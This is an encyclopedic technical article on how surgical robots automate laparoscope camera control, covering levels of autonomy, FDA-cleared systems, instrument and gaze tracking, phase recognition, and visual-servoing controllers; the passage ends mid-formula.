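# Autonomous and semi-autonomous camera control in surgical robots: objectives, override and accountability

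## The surgical camera and the degrees of automation

In autonomous camera control, software determines when and where a camera moves during an operation. It is used mainly in keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon works through small cuts and sees the inside of the body only on a screen. In semi-autonomous camera control, the software works out each movement but the surgeon triggers or approves it. A few products on sale offer these functions, and research laboratories have built many more. Other software marks anatomy or disease on the same picture, so a surgeon may depend on software both for the view and for part of its interpretation.

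### The keyhole set-up

In a keyhole operation on the abdomen, the surgical team passes several narrow tubes, called trocars, through the body wall. Long, thin instruments go through some of them, and the laparoscope, a rigid rod with a camera and a light source, goes through another and sends its picture to a monitor. Patients have smaller scars and recover faster than after open surgery, but the surgeon cannot see inside the abdomen directly and works from a picture that shows only a small part of it at a time.

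The surgeon usually has an instrument in each hand, so a second person holds the laparoscope and moves it on spoken instructions, as *Robots in laparoscopic surgery* (2019) describes. This person is often a junior surgeon in training. *User interfaces for actuated scope maneuvering in surgical systems* (Hamza, Baez and colleagues, 2023) lists the common problems: the assistant tires, the assistant's hand trembles, the two people misunderstand each other, and the lens touches an organ and needs cleaning. An inexperienced assistant may also rotate the laparoscope accidentally, which can lead the surgeon to mistake one structure for another. The assistant may also stand twisted or stooped for long periods while keeping one hand still, according to *Ergonomics in handheld and robot-assisted camera control*, a randomised trial of a robotic holder.

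### Four movements through a fixed point

A free rigid object can move in six independent ways: it can shift along three axes and turn about three. A laparoscope loses two of these where it crosses the body wall, because shifting sideways there would drag on the incision. In the four that remain, the camera can tilt up and down, tilt left and right, slide in and out, and roll about its own length. Engineers call the fixed point in the body wall the remote centre of motion. The rod has to turn about this point even though the robot's motors are some distance away, outside the patient.

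This matters for any software that steers the camera, because tilting the camera also moves its tip along an arc. With 15 cm of the rod inside the body, a tilt of 10 degrees moves the tip by about 2.6 cm, which may be enough to bring it against tissue. With a forward-looking laparoscope, the position of the tip also determines the direction of view, since the rod must lie on the line from the pivot to the tip. Roll only turns the picture on the screen. To see a structure from the side, surgeons can use a laparoscope with an angled lens, often 30 degrees. Rolling this kind of laparoscope swings the line of sight around a cone.

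Some robot arms keep to the pivot through the geometry of their linkages, while others compute it. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) record that Senhance, a console-operated robot from Asensus Surgical, has a "digital fulcrum" that reduces the twisting force at the incision. Several commercial camera holders offer only three of the four movements, leaving out roll. In *Robotic Endoscope Control Via Autonomous Instrument Tracking*, Gruijthuijsen, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2022) describe a laboratory system that uses all four, in which the two tilts follow the instruments, a separate instruction sets the distance, and roll keeps the horizon level.

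### At the bedside and at the console

Automation means something different in each of the two settings where surgeons use robotic cameras. In the first, the surgeon stands at the bedside using ordinary hand-held instruments, and a motorised arm takes over the assistant's job of holding the laparoscope. Simpler, unpowered holders can lock the laparoscope in position, but the surgeon must free a hand to adjust them.

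In a teleoperated system such as Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console, and robot arms reproduce the surgeon's hand movements. One arm holds the camera, which stays still until the surgeon presses a foot pedal, the clutch, to switch the hand controls from the instruments to the camera. The surgeon cannot work both at once, and Hamza and colleagues say that switching interrupts the flow of the operation. Since the surgeon already does the camera assistant's job, automation could instead remove the need to switch, and with it the temptation to put up with a poor view rather than stop to correct it.

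The two settings also differ in what the machine can measure. A teleoperated robot carries its own instruments and has joint readings for them. A bedside camera holder has no such readings for the instruments in the surgeon's hands, so its software usually has to find them in the camera image.

### From AESOP to software that follows instruments

Robots held the camera in abdominal surgery before they held the instruments. The first to reach the US market was AESOP (Automated Endoscopic System for Optimal Positioning), made by Computer Motion in California. Most histories, including *Robotic Surgery in Urology*, date its clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to 1994, though Lee and colleagues give 1993. The first version had a foot pedal or hand control, according to *Robotic Surgical Management of Complicated Diverticulitis*. Later generations had the voice control that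 writers often associate with AESOP. *Innovation in gastrointestinal surgery* describes how Computer Motion then combined AESOP with two instrument arms and a console to make ZEUS. Intuitive Surgical, founded in 1995, also gave its first prototype a third arm for the camera. It later took over Computer Motion, and AESOP is no longer on sale.

Later bedside holders mostly changed how the surgeon gave commands. With FreeHand, which reached the US market in 2009, the surgeon wears a headset and presses a footswitch to engage the movement. SOLOASSIST II (2018) responds to a joystick or voice commands. A smaller group added software that finds the instruments in the image and moves the camera to follow them. Hamza and colleagues put three rigid-laparoscope holders in this group: the French ViKY, the Iranian RoboLens and the Israeli AutoLap. Gruijthuijsen and colleagues knew of only one, AutoLap,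 that was said to steer by the image, and they found no published technical account of how it did so. Outsiders evidently have trouble establishing what commercial systems do. A more recent example is ScoPilot, an instrument-following function for Moon Surgical's bedside robot Maestro.

Robotic holders have not become routine, which Gruijthuijsen and colleagues attribute to the controls. A typical holder accepts six commands (up, down, left, right, in, out), so a precise adjustment takes several commands, and the surgeon has to think about the camera instead of the operation. This is the main practical argument for letting software do more. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of autonomous surgical assistants, of which 69% concerned camera guidance. All 32 took place in simulators, on artificial models or on tissue outside a living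 body. The review's selection criteria favoured such experiments, but Colan, Davila and colleagues also judge that most of the technology remains pre-clinical.

### Who decides when, and who decides where

Surgical camera systems can be classified by who decides when the camera moves and who decides where it goes. If the surgeon decides both, the camera is remote-controlled. If the surgeon decides when and the software decides where, control is semi-autonomous. If the software decides both for as long as the function is on, control is autonomous. These criteria are more useful than a system's label, since labels are used loosely, or its interface, which is a poor guide to how much it automates.

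| Camera function | Who decides when | Who decides where | Type of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick, pedal, or a spoken "left" or "in" | Surgeon | Surgeon | Remote-controlled |
| Single request to centre one instrument | Surgeon | Software | Semi-autonomous |
| Continuous instrument following | Software | Software, under a fixed rule | Autonomous while on |
| View that changes with the phase of the operation | Software | Software, which also selects the rule | Autonomous while on |

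Voice control effectively appears twice in the table. A surgeon who says "left" to an AESOP arm chooses when and in which direction the camera moves, just as with a joystick. If the surgeon instead asks the camera to focus on the right-hand instrument, the software determines the movement. Gruijthuijsen and colleagues call commands of this second type "semantically rich" and argue for them because they resemble what surgeons already say to human assistants.

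Control becomes autonomous if the camera keeps following the instrument after that first request. In their system, the camera starts moving without a signal from the surgeon when the tracked point drifts too far from the centre of the picture, and stops, also without a signal, once the point is back near the centre. Hamza and colleagues call AutoLap and ViKY "semi-autonomous" for much the same behaviour, so readers comparing publications should go by what the camera does rather than the label.

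Instrument following still leaves the surgeon a good deal of indirect control, because the rule is simple and a surgeon who knows it can move the camera by moving an instrument. With a phase-dependent view, the software estimates which step of the operation is under way, such as dissection or suturing, and changes the framing to suit. The surgeon may not know that the rule has changed until the picture moves. This makes a phase-dependent view considerably harder to predict than instrument following, although both fall in the same class under the two questions.

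### Levels of autonomy

Surgical roboticists more often use a numbered scale, which they adapted from the one for self-driving cars. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels:

- **Level 0, no autonomy.** The robot follows the user's commands. Teleoperated robots belong here, even if they scale the surgeon's movements down.
- **Level 1, robot assistance.** The robot gives some mechanical guidance, but the human has continuous control.
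- **Level 2, task autonomy.** The human starts a specific task and the robot carries it out. Control is discrete: the surgeon monitors and steps in as needed.
- **Level 3, conditional autonomy.** The robot generates strategies for a task, and the human selects or approves one.
- **Level 4, high autonomy.** The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision.
- **Level 5, full autonomy.** The robot performs a whole operation with no human. Yang and colleagues called this science fiction.

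*Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, distinguishes more clearly between the middle levels. At Level 2, the robot has control for the duration of the task, but the surgeon supplies the information that defines it. At Level 3, the robot extracts that information from the scene and updates its plan as it goes.

Neither paper assigns a level to a camera that follows instruments. Level 2, task autonomy, fits best because the surgeon controls the camera only intermittently, switching the function on and choosing which instrument to follow before the machine takes over. Gruijthuijsen and colleagues likewise hold that an ideal camera assistant should work at no higher level than task autonomy, since a more independent camera would make no use of the surgeon's presence. There is a case for Level 1, because the surgeon controls the instruments continuously and the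 camera only follows them, but the level should describe control of the camera.

Views that change with the phase of the operation are hard to place on the scale. Software that reads the phase from the image does what Attanasio and colleagues expect at Level 3. Yang and colleagues, however, require a human to select or approve the strategy at that level, and software that changes the view unprompted skips this step. If the software instead proposes a new view and waits for the surgeon to accept it, Level 3 fits rather well, even though the surgeon again decides when the camera moves and control is only semi-autonomous. The scale largely tracks how much planning the machine does, which is different from how much freedom it has to act.

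Attanasio and colleagues separately distinguish "automatic" behaviour, which is predictable and adapts only within narrow limits, from "autonomous" behaviour, in which the machine can re-plan after a large change in conditions. By their usage, a camera that follows a fixed rule to keep an instrument tip in the middle of the picture is automatic, no matter how little the surgeon does to control it.

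### Why one number does not describe a robot

Most surgical robots perform several functions with different degrees of autonomy. With Senhance, for example, the surgeon teleoperates the instruments, which is Level 0 in the scheme of Yang and colleagues, while the automated camera control points to Level 2. Lee and colleagues rank each robot by its highest capability, so they place Senhance as a whole at Level 2. A hospital that read only this rating might expect the robot to act on tissue by itself. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, had the same difficulty with a simpler four-step scale, from direct control to full autonomy, and acknowledged that many commercial systems fall into two or more categories.

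Authors also number the levels differently, so a level means little unless the scale is named. Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for equipment without a robot and move teleoperation up to Level 1. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article, also counts teleoperation as Level 1, but it puts robots that mill bone to a surgeon-approved plan at Level 4, whereas Lee and colleagues put them at Level 3.

It is better to describe each function separately, as *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review, recommends. The review separates gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action, each of which a machine may do under more or less supervision. "Teleoperated instruments, camera at Level 2 while following is on" is longer than "a Level 2 robot", but it lets the surgical team know which part may move without a command.

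### What the FDA has cleared

The most complete count of surgical robots by level of automation comes from a review by Lee and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. They searched three FDA databases for robots cleared between 2015 and 2023, screened 37,981 records and identified 49 distinct robots.

| Level (scale of Lee and colleagues) | Robots | With clinical test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | 42 | 13 |
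| 2, task autonomy | 4 | 3 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | – |

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles, and none is a camera system. Of the 49 robots, 44 came to market through 510(k) clearance, which is based on similarity to a device already legally on sale, and five through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no such predecessor. Nineteen of the 49 had accompanying clinical data. The share was higher at Levels 2 and 3, but those groups contain only seven robots, too few to draw much from the difference.

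Lee and colleagues found machine learning functions in the FDA submissions of only two robots, Senhance and a surgical arm called Cirq. Automated camera control was among the few uses they identified. The makers of three other robots advertised machine learning on their websites, but the FDA summaries did not mention it.

The review is reliable in showing that surgeons directly control nearly everything, but it is less helpful on cameras. A single researcher screened the records, and the classification drew on manufacturers' websites as well as FDA documents, so a robot's level partly reflects what its maker says it can do. AutoLap, which Hamza and colleagues list as reaching the US market in 2016 with instrument tracking, does not appear among the robots at Level 2 or 3. Lee and colleagues may have ranked it at Level 1, or they may have counted it under Senhance, since they grouped older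 robots with a company's newest version and Senhance's maker had bought AutoLap's developer. Either way, the four robots at Level 2 are not a count of the cleared systems whose cameras can move by themselves.

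## How the system locates instruments and infers the wanted view

Software that moves the camera has to measure the position of the instruments, which it does with varying success, and infer what the surgeon wants to see. Most systems infer this by assuming that surgeons want to look where their instruments are.

### Position from joint readings

In a teleoperated robot, sensors record how far each joint has turned or slid. Starting at the base of the arm, the software combines these readings with the known dimensions of each segment to work out where the instrument tip is. Each joint contributes a transform, a matrix that describes one rotation and one shift, and the product of all the transforms gives the position of the tip relative to the base. To steer the camera, the software needs that position relative to the lens, so it does a similar calculation for the arm that holds the camera:

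*tip relative to lens* = (*A* · *X*)⁻¹ · *b*

Here *b* is the position of the tip relative to the base, *A* is the position and orientation of the end of the camera arm, and *X* is the fixed offset from the end of that arm to the lens. The joint readings supply *A* and *b*. Engineers have to measure *X* separately, usually by filming a pattern of known size from several arm positions. If the camera and the instruments are on separate arms, the software also needs the position of one arm's base relative to the other's.

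Any error in this camera-to-arm calibration carries over into the view. If the measured orientation of the lens is off by one degree, the software misplaces an instrument 10 cm away by about 1.7 mm. A controller that uses only joint readings cannot correct this, so the tip settles slightly off centre. Gruijthuijsen and colleagues argue that small calibration errors are acceptable when the aim is to keep an instrument within a region of the picture rather than at an exact point. Errors grow if cable-driven instruments bend under load, or if someone knocks an arm after calibration.

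Smoke and blood do not affect joint readings, and the software can use them to locate an instrument that is outside the picture. Researchers have used joint readings to guide a da Vinci camera during bladder reconstruction on tissue outside the body, following either one instrument or the midpoint between two. Hand-held instruments have no joint sensors, so one laboratory tracked them with a motion-capture system that used eight infrared cameras in the operating room and four reflective markers on each instrument. Gruijthuijsen and colleagues point out that such a system adds considerable cost and that tracking stops when something blocks the line of sight to the markers.

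### Markers on the instruments

Most bedside systems locate instruments in the laparoscope's own image, which requires no extra equipment in the operating room. The older method is to put a coloured ring or stripe on each instrument and have the software search for that colour. This takes little computing power and no training data. However, a marker's position in a flat image does not alone give the instrument's distance from the camera, so the viewing distance can drift.

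Markers are not widely used in abdominal surgery, mostly for practical reasons. They have to survive sterilisation, and hospitals have to buy or modify instruments to carry them. Tissue tends to cover a marker near the tip, while one further back may be out of view because surgeons keep the camera close to their work. Blood, smoke, reflections and shadows can hide or discolour a marker anywhere on the instrument, so accuracy depends heavily on how clean the scene is.

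Printed black-and-white codes have similar problems. In *Reducing Workload during Brain Surgery with Robot-Assisted Autonomous Exoscope*, Iovene, Casella and colleagues consider such codes unreliable around blood, smoke and fluid, though they note that one group used them to move a da Vinci camera. Synaptive Medical's Modus V, a commercial product for brain surgery, does use markers, but its camera stays outside the body.

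### Neural networks that find the tip

A neural network can learn to recognise unmodified instruments from labelled pictures. Iovene and colleagues trained one on 5,900 images to draw a box around the tip of a specific instrument, and took the centre of the box as the tip's position. Their camera had two lenses, so the software found the tip in both pictures and used the difference between its two positions to calculate how far it was from the camera.

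On images held back from training, the network scored an average precision of 99.3%, a measure that combines how many tips it found with how many of its detections were correct. However, the camera was off its target position by about 1.5 cm on average when the instrument moved at 2 cm per second, and by about 2.4 cm at 4.8 cm per second. Iovene and colleagues attribute these errors to the time needed for detection, the robot's response and a 0.5 cm tolerance they had set. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a camera will follow a moving hand closely.

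Detection is also harder in recordings with more clutter. In *Semantic-Coupled Perception Framework for Autonomous Laparoscope Control*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a detector with software that tracks points from frame to frame, and tested the combination on public recordings at 1,280 by 720 pixels. The average error was 13 pixels in recordings of robotic prostate surgery, 21 in suturing exercises where the needle kept leaving the picture, and 37 in an exercise with overlapping blocks. The software also confused one object with another in all three sets.

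Neither a network nor a marker-based system can find an instrument that is out of view or fully hidden. A network trained on one grasper may also miss a stapler, or the same grasper covered in blood, unless its training images included something similar.

### A complete system that uses only the camera

The laboratory system of Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, from 2022, shows how these parts fit together and how well they have to work. It uses a laparoscope with two lenses and finds the instruments as follows:

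1. A neural network labels every pixel as instrument or background.
2. The software thins each instrument-shaped area to a line one pixel wide, and converts the lines into a graph of points and connections.
3. It looks for points where a line meets the edge of the picture, which is where an instrument enters. It discards anything that has no connection to the edge.
4. From each free end of a line, it traces a path back to an entry point, choosing the route that changes direction least. This helps to separate instruments that cross. The free end is the tip.
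5. It uses the entry points to decide which instrument is in the left hand and which is in the right.
6. It finds each tip in the picture from the other lens and calculates the depth.

The surgeon's instructions depend on which hand each instrument tip belongs to. An ordinary tip detector would be simpler but would not show this. Depth is the least reliable measurement because the lenses are only 1.6 mm apart, so a tiny mismatch between the two pictures causes a large error in distance. A filter smooths the estimates and fills gaps of up to one second.

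The method tolerates partial obstruction as long as a visible path connects the entry point to the tip. If tissue covers the tip, the software treats the furthest visible point on the shaft as the tip and follows that wrong point without warning. If something covers the entry point, the software misses the instrument.

Gruijthuijsen and colleagues tested the tip finder on 379 frames from their own user study. It found 62% of the tips in those frames, and 72% of the tips it reported were correct. It located at least one tip correctly in 84% of frames. The standard for a correct estimate was fairly loose, allowing an error of about 67 pixels in a picture 1,080 pixels high. The network had learned from 1,110 images of a training box, and the researchers say that use in patients would require new images with blood, smoke and blur.

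The surgeon can tell the system to follow the right instrument, the left instrument or a weighted point between them, and can change the weighting or stop the tracking. In manual mode, the surgeon moves the laparoscope by hand while the robot carries its weight and damps tremor. The system switches to this mode if it has detected no instrument for ten seconds.

Eight people tested the system on a standard training exercise in gynaecological surgery. Two were surgeons, four were novices, and two were members of the research team who had practised until they stopped improving. They had five minutes to pick up small coloured pins with one hand, pass them to the other and put them in matching pockets. The exercise is impossible with a fixed camera because the pockets do not all fit in one view. Each person did it five times without a human camera assistant.

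The 40 attempts took 172 seconds on average, and only one ran over five minutes. The average time fell from 209 seconds on the first attempt to 144 on the last. When an instrument strayed into the outer part of the picture, the camera took about three seconds to bring it back. About a third of a second of this was a delay in measuring the tip's position, caused mostly by the device that transferred the video to the computer. The instrument was in the central target zone 46% of the time and in the outermost zone 31% of the time. Gruijthuijsen and colleagues describe this as keeping the tip in the target zone "for most of the time", although 46% is less than half. In three cases a participant moved too fast, the instruments disappeared from view, and someone had to reposition the camera by hand.

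The results show that a camera can be useful even if its software misses more than a third of the instrument tips, because the filter covers short gaps and the view only has to be roughly right. The study did not compare the camera with a human assistant, so the results don't establish whether it performs as well as one.

Participants also ended up using only the mode that follows the dominant hand. In early trials, following a point between the instruments proved confusing, because people concentrating on the task forgot about their other hand and let it wander, which moved the camera too.

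### Gaze and head tracking

Another approach is to measure where the surgeon is looking. An eye tracker, worn as glasses or mounted near the monitor, estimates the direction of gaze and converts it into a point on the picture. A head tracker, which uses a motion sensor in a headset, is simpler but less precise, because people often move their eyes without turning their heads. Gruijthuijsen and colleagues describe a proposal that combines head tracking with instrument tracking. The surgeon wears a virtual reality headset, and the camera centres on a weighted average of the instruments' positions and the surgeon's estimated point of focus.

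Eye trackers need calibration because an error of one degree moves the estimated gaze point by about 1.7 cm on a monitor one metre away. Tracking glasses can also slip during a long operation. *SurgGaze* (2026) describes a way to calibrate wearable trackers from gallbladder operations themselves. When an instrument with a single tip, such as a hook, touches tissue, the method treats the point of contact as the surgeon's gaze point. It needs frequent contacts of this kind, which its developers expect in most keyhole operations.

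Gaze tracking still works when smoke or tissue hides the instruments, but it fails when the surgeon looks away from the monitor. Gaze is also hard to interpret, because a surgeon may glance at the edge of the picture without wanting the camera to move there. A camera that followed every glance would be exhausting to use. If the surgeon has to confirm each movement, gaze becomes one more control to operate. Zhao and colleagues make this objection to gaze, head and voice control.

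### Do surgeons want to look where the tools are?

The assumption behind instrument tracking is reasonable for close work, because surgeons who are dissecting or suturing generally watch the point where the instrument meets the tissue. The calibration method in *SurgGaze* depends on this. The assumption fails in three ordinary situations.

Before cutting a vessel or duct, a surgeon may hold the instruments still and want to inspect the area from further back or from another side. A camera that follows the instrument tips stays where it is, because the tips have not moved. The surgeon could shift the view by moving an instrument, but only by moving it among structures that nobody has checked yet.

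The second situation arises when the surgeon fetches a tool from outside the view, for example after changing instruments. Software that relies on the image can't follow the tool until its tip appears. With joint readings, it could find the tip immediately, but it would still have to choose between moving toward the new instrument and staying on the tissue held by the surgeon's other instrument. Iovene and colleagues warn that instruments outside the view may accidentally touch delicate structures, while a camera that leaves the operating site stops the surgeon from seeing it.

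Surgeons also often hold tissue taut with one instrument while they work with the other. The held tissue may slip, tear or bleed even while the instrument holding it is idle. A camera that follows the dominant hand can let this tissue move out of view. Following the midpoint keeps both instruments closer to the centre, but participants in the 2022 study found this mode confusing.

Measuring the tips more accurately would not help in any of these situations, because it would not reveal what the surgeon intends. Surgeons' requests for camera movements reflect this. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) lists six basic requests, developed with clinicians: focus, overview, search tip, follow tip, level horizon and stop. Only two are explicitly about finding or following an instrument.

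### Recognising the phase of the operation

Many researchers now try to infer the operator's intention from the phase of the operation. During suturing, for example, the software can keep the needle in view and ignore an instrument that is not in use. It can recognise the phase from video, joint readings or both. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026) describes an earlier system that used joint data from two da Vinci arms to recognise phases of a suturing task and move the camera automatically to suit each one.

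In 2022, Gruijthuijsen and colleagues considered this approach promising but impractical, because building a reliable model of an entire operation took too much effort. Recognition has since become fairly accurate on short tasks, where a phase is a step within a single task, such as suturing, rather than a stage of a whole operation. Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on the same three sets of recordings. Their own method identified the phase correctly about 90% of the time on prostate surgery, 92% on the block exercise and 90% on suturing, compared with 88%, 81% and 89% for STSANet, a method from 2025.

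A moving camera makes recognition harder because stationary objects appear to move across the picture. Zhao and colleagues raised accuracy on the prostate recordings from 67% to 82% by correcting for the camera's motion. The problem is particularly relevant to autonomous cameras because their own movements can disrupt the recognition that guides them.

Zhao and colleagues also use the phase to improve tracking. Once the software has identified the phase, it treats the object the surgeon is handling as attached to the active instrument and everything else as stationary. If a needle disappears behind an instrument, the software keeps the needle's estimated position fixed relative to that instrument. With this addition, the average tracking errors on the prostate, suturing and block recordings fell to between 2.5 and 7 pixels.

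They then tested the full system on a robot arm above a training box. Four operators, including novices and experts, moved blocks between pegs and tied sutures, completing 20 trials of each task with each type of camera control. The table gives the average results.

| Task and measure | Fixed camera | Phase-based view, ordinary tracking | Phase-based view, phase-corrected tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
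| Blocks: time target was in central region | 43% | 73% | 71% |
| Blocks: times target left outer region | 12.3 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Blocks: completion time | 171 s | 150 s | 138 s |
| Suturing: time target was in central region | 60% | 78% | 79% |
| Suturing: times target left outer region | 14.8 | 18.2 | 7.6 |
| Suturing: completion time | 142 s | 150 s | 110 s |

Both moving cameras used the same phase recognition and the same rule for choosing what to centre. The difference between them therefore comes from better tracking rather than a better choice of view. The experiment also didn't include a camera that simply followed an instrument tip, so it cannot show whether recognising the phase improves on that approach.

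It does show that phase recognition is of limited use without reliable tracking. With ordinary tracking, the target left the outer region more often than with a fixed camera, and suturing took slightly longer. When the operator passed the needle from one instrument to the other, the tracker sometimes lost it and drifted onto the instrument moving away, pulling the view with it. The corrected version avoided this in the training box, where the objects were rigid. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested it in a living body, where tissue stretches and moves with each breath.

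Phase recognition only partly handles the three situations above. In this experiment, the camera centred on the average position of the active instruments and the objects they were handling. That would keep held tissue in view if the designers had defined holding as an active role. It would help little when a surgeon has stopped to inspect something, and it would not bring an unseen instrument into view.

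Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining*, look for purposeful work more directly, by comparing tissue movement near the instrument with tissue movement elsewhere. This separates real manipulation from idle movement, although an instrument holding tissue still would presumably register as idle. On silicone models and pig tissue, their system centred the view with 35% less error than junior surgeons and reduced shaking by 62%. These measures assess steadiness and centring, at which a machine should do well, more than whether the system chose the right thing to look at. Zhou and colleagues accept that video cannot reveal everything the surgeon intends, so they provide an optional speech channel.

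Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload*, instead train software to predict which tissue the surgeon will work on next and to centre the view there. This comes closer to what a surgeon needs when inspecting before a cut, because the camera can move before an instrument arrives. However, the training labels come from instrument paths in past operations, so they may omit places that surgeons examined but never touched.

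All of these methods also have to work across different operations. *SurgStreamer* (2026), a system that watches surgical video and raises alerts, has one part that recognizes tools, actions and phases and another that reasons about them. For a new type of operation, its developers had to adapt the recognition part, but they could reuse the reasoning part when they gave it correct information about the scene. A camera that depends on phase recognition would probably need similar work for each type of operation.

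## What the camera controller optimises

After the software estimates where the instruments are and what the surgeon probably wants to see, a controller turns those estimates into camera movement. It compares the current image with a desired one and moves the camera to reduce the difference, a method called visual servoing. The comparison covers only a few quantities, such as the distance between an instrument tip and the centre of the image. The surgeon's view therefore depends heavily on which quantities the developers included and how they weighted them.

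### From an error in the picture to a movement

The calculation starts from a simple model of a camera, which relates a point in the body to its position in the picture:

*x* = *f X* / *Z*

Here *X* is the point's sideways distance from the line of sight, *Z* is its distance in front of the lens, and *f* is the focal length in pixels. *x* is the number of pixels between the point and the centre of the picture. The same formula gives the vertical position. Because *Z* is in the denominator, the same hand movement crosses more of the picture when the camera is close.

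The controller then calculates an error:

*e* = *s* − *s*∗

*s* is the target's measured position, and *s*∗ is its desired position, usually the centre of the picture. When the target is a weighted point between two instruments, Gruijthuijsen and colleagues calculate it as (1 − *w*) times the left tip's position plus *w* times the right tip's position. The camera follows only the left instrument when *w* is 0 and only the right when *w* is 1.

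The visual-servoing law turns the error into a camera velocity:

*v* = −λ *L*⁺ *e*

The velocity *v* has six components, three for shifting the camera and three for turning it. The interaction matrix, *L*, describes how fast the target moves across the picture for each kind of camera movement. To work out the camera velocity from the required motion in the picture, the controller uses the pseudoinverse *L*⁺, which gives the smallest velocity that produces that motion. The minus sign makes the error shrink, and the gain λ sets how quickly.

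Zhou and colleagues print the matrix for a single point. With *x* and *y* divided by the focal length, its two rows are:

| | Shift right | Shift down | Shift forward | Turn about horizontal axis | Turn about vertical axis | Roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal motion in picture | −1/*Z* | 0 | *x*/*Z* | *xy* | −(1 + *x*²) | *y* |
| Vertical motion in picture | 0 | −1/*Z* | *y*/*Z* | 1 + *y*² | −*xy* | −*x* |

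The distance *Z* appears only in the matrix's three translation columns. If the software overestimates *Z*, it underestimates the effect of translating the camera and translates it too fast. Zhou and colleagues calculate the matrix for the desired position and distance instead of the current ones, a common simplification that works best when the target is already near its desired position.

If the matrix is accurate and nothing restricts the camera, the error shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time. With the gain λ at 1 per second, 37% of the error remains after one second and 5% after three. A higher gain makes the camera faster but overshooting more likely, because the controller is reacting to a slightly outdated picture.

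### Pivot and speed limits

The law above ignores the pivot, where the rod's sideways speed has to be zero. Because of this constraint, the controller cannot turn the rod without also moving its tip sideways, or the reverse. In *A Unified Benchmark for RCM-Constrained Visual Servoing*, Zhang and Li (2026) give the rod's turning rate as the sideways speed of the tip divided by the length of rod inside the body. With 100 mm inside, a tip moving sideways at 10 mm per second turns the line of sight by 5.7 degrees per second.

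Zhou and colleagues handle the pivot by adding a second error, the distance between the rod and the trocar, and reducing both errors with the same control law. Other controllers use quadratic programming, in which a solver looks for the movement that minimises an objective function while satisfying the pivot constraint and the limits on joint angles and speeds. Zhang and Li compared six controllers of these and related types on a simulated industrial arm. All six kept the pivot error small in ordinary motion, and the error peaked at about 0.5 mm for those that continually corrected the measured error.

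The differences between the three controllers appeared when the arm passed close to a singular configuration, a posture in which a small camera movement requires very fast joint motion. The two controllers without a constrained solver lost the target, and the one using the pseudoinverse also pulled the rod visibly away from the trocar. The quadratic program kept tracking the target and held the rod at the trocar, apart from brief fluctuations. This strongly supports including joint limits in the calculation itself, although the simulation left out the forces between the rod and the body.

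A real trocar also moves, because the body wall is soft. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that shifts its estimate of the pivot when the sideways contact force exceeds 5 newtons. When the researchers pushed steadily on the wall of a training box, the force rose and then fell back towards normal, whereas with a fixed pivot it stayed high. The controller prioritises keeping the pivot in place over tracking instruments, so it can track them using only movements that don't displace the pivot.

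Developers also limit the camera's speed, and the right limit depends on the patient. *Robotic infant surgery with 3 mm instruments* describes operations on piglets with a robot whose camera responds to the surgeon's eyes and head. The camera paused before moving in or out, and then moved too fast for the chest of a 6 kg animal. The manufacturer had chosen the delay and the higher speed after feedback from surgeons who operate on adults. The surgeons avoided hitting organs with the camera only by learning to anticipate the delay.

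### Dead zones

Working instruments are rarely still, so a camera that corrected every small error would keep the picture moving. Most controllers therefore have a dead zone around the centre, where they treat the error as zero.

Li and colleagues set the radius of the dead zone at 50 pixels, in a picture that is apparently about 640 by 480 pixels. Each instrument outside the dead zone exerts a virtual pull on the camera, which reaches a maximum of 10 newtons at 200 pixels from the centre. Pulls from instruments on opposite sides partly cancel out. Li and colleagues describe the pull as continuous, but their printed formula jumps from zero to 5 newtons at the edge of the dead zone. A damping term would soften the start of the movement, but an instrument hovering near the edge could still switch the pull on and off repeatedly.

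A controller can use different boundaries for starting and stopping camera movement. Gruijthuijsen and colleagues put a transition zone between the two, so their camera moves less often but further each time.

### The zoom rule

Few surgical controllers change the magnification of the lens. When they "zoom", they slide the laparoscope in or out. One common rule sets the distance from the spread of the instrument tips, and *Homography-based Visual Servoing with Remote Center of Motion* traces it to an early system that tracked tools with markers. If the tips are *D* millimetres apart and the designers want them *p* pixels apart in the picture, the wanted distance is:

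*Z*∗ = *f D* / *p*

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a target spread of 400 pixels between the instrument tips in the image, the camera sits 75 mm from the tips when they are 30 mm apart. If the surgeon moves them to 60 mm apart, the distance doubles to 150 mm. This rule often gives a suitable view, since surgeons tend to keep their hands close together for fine dissection and further apart when they rearrange tissue. It works less well when one instrument holds an organ aside while the other dissects, because the camera backs away just when the surgeon needs detail. The distance also needs upper and lower limits, since withdrawing the camera by 75 mm could pull the lens back into the trocar.

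With only one target, the controller can estimate distance from the target's apparent size. Zhang and Li calculate the distance as *Z*∗√(*a*∗/*a*), where *Z*∗ is the desired distance, *a* is the target's area in the image and *a*∗ is its desired area. If the target covers four times the desired area, the camera is at half the desired distance and has to withdraw. This can go wrong when tissue hides part of the instrument, because the visible area shrinks and the camera moves closer.

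### One cost with four weights

A controller can combine these aims in a single number, the cost, and choose the movement that makes it smallest. A simple version is:

*J* = *w*₁|*e*|² + *w*₂(*Z* − *Z*∗)² + *w*₃|*u*|² + *w*₄ρ²

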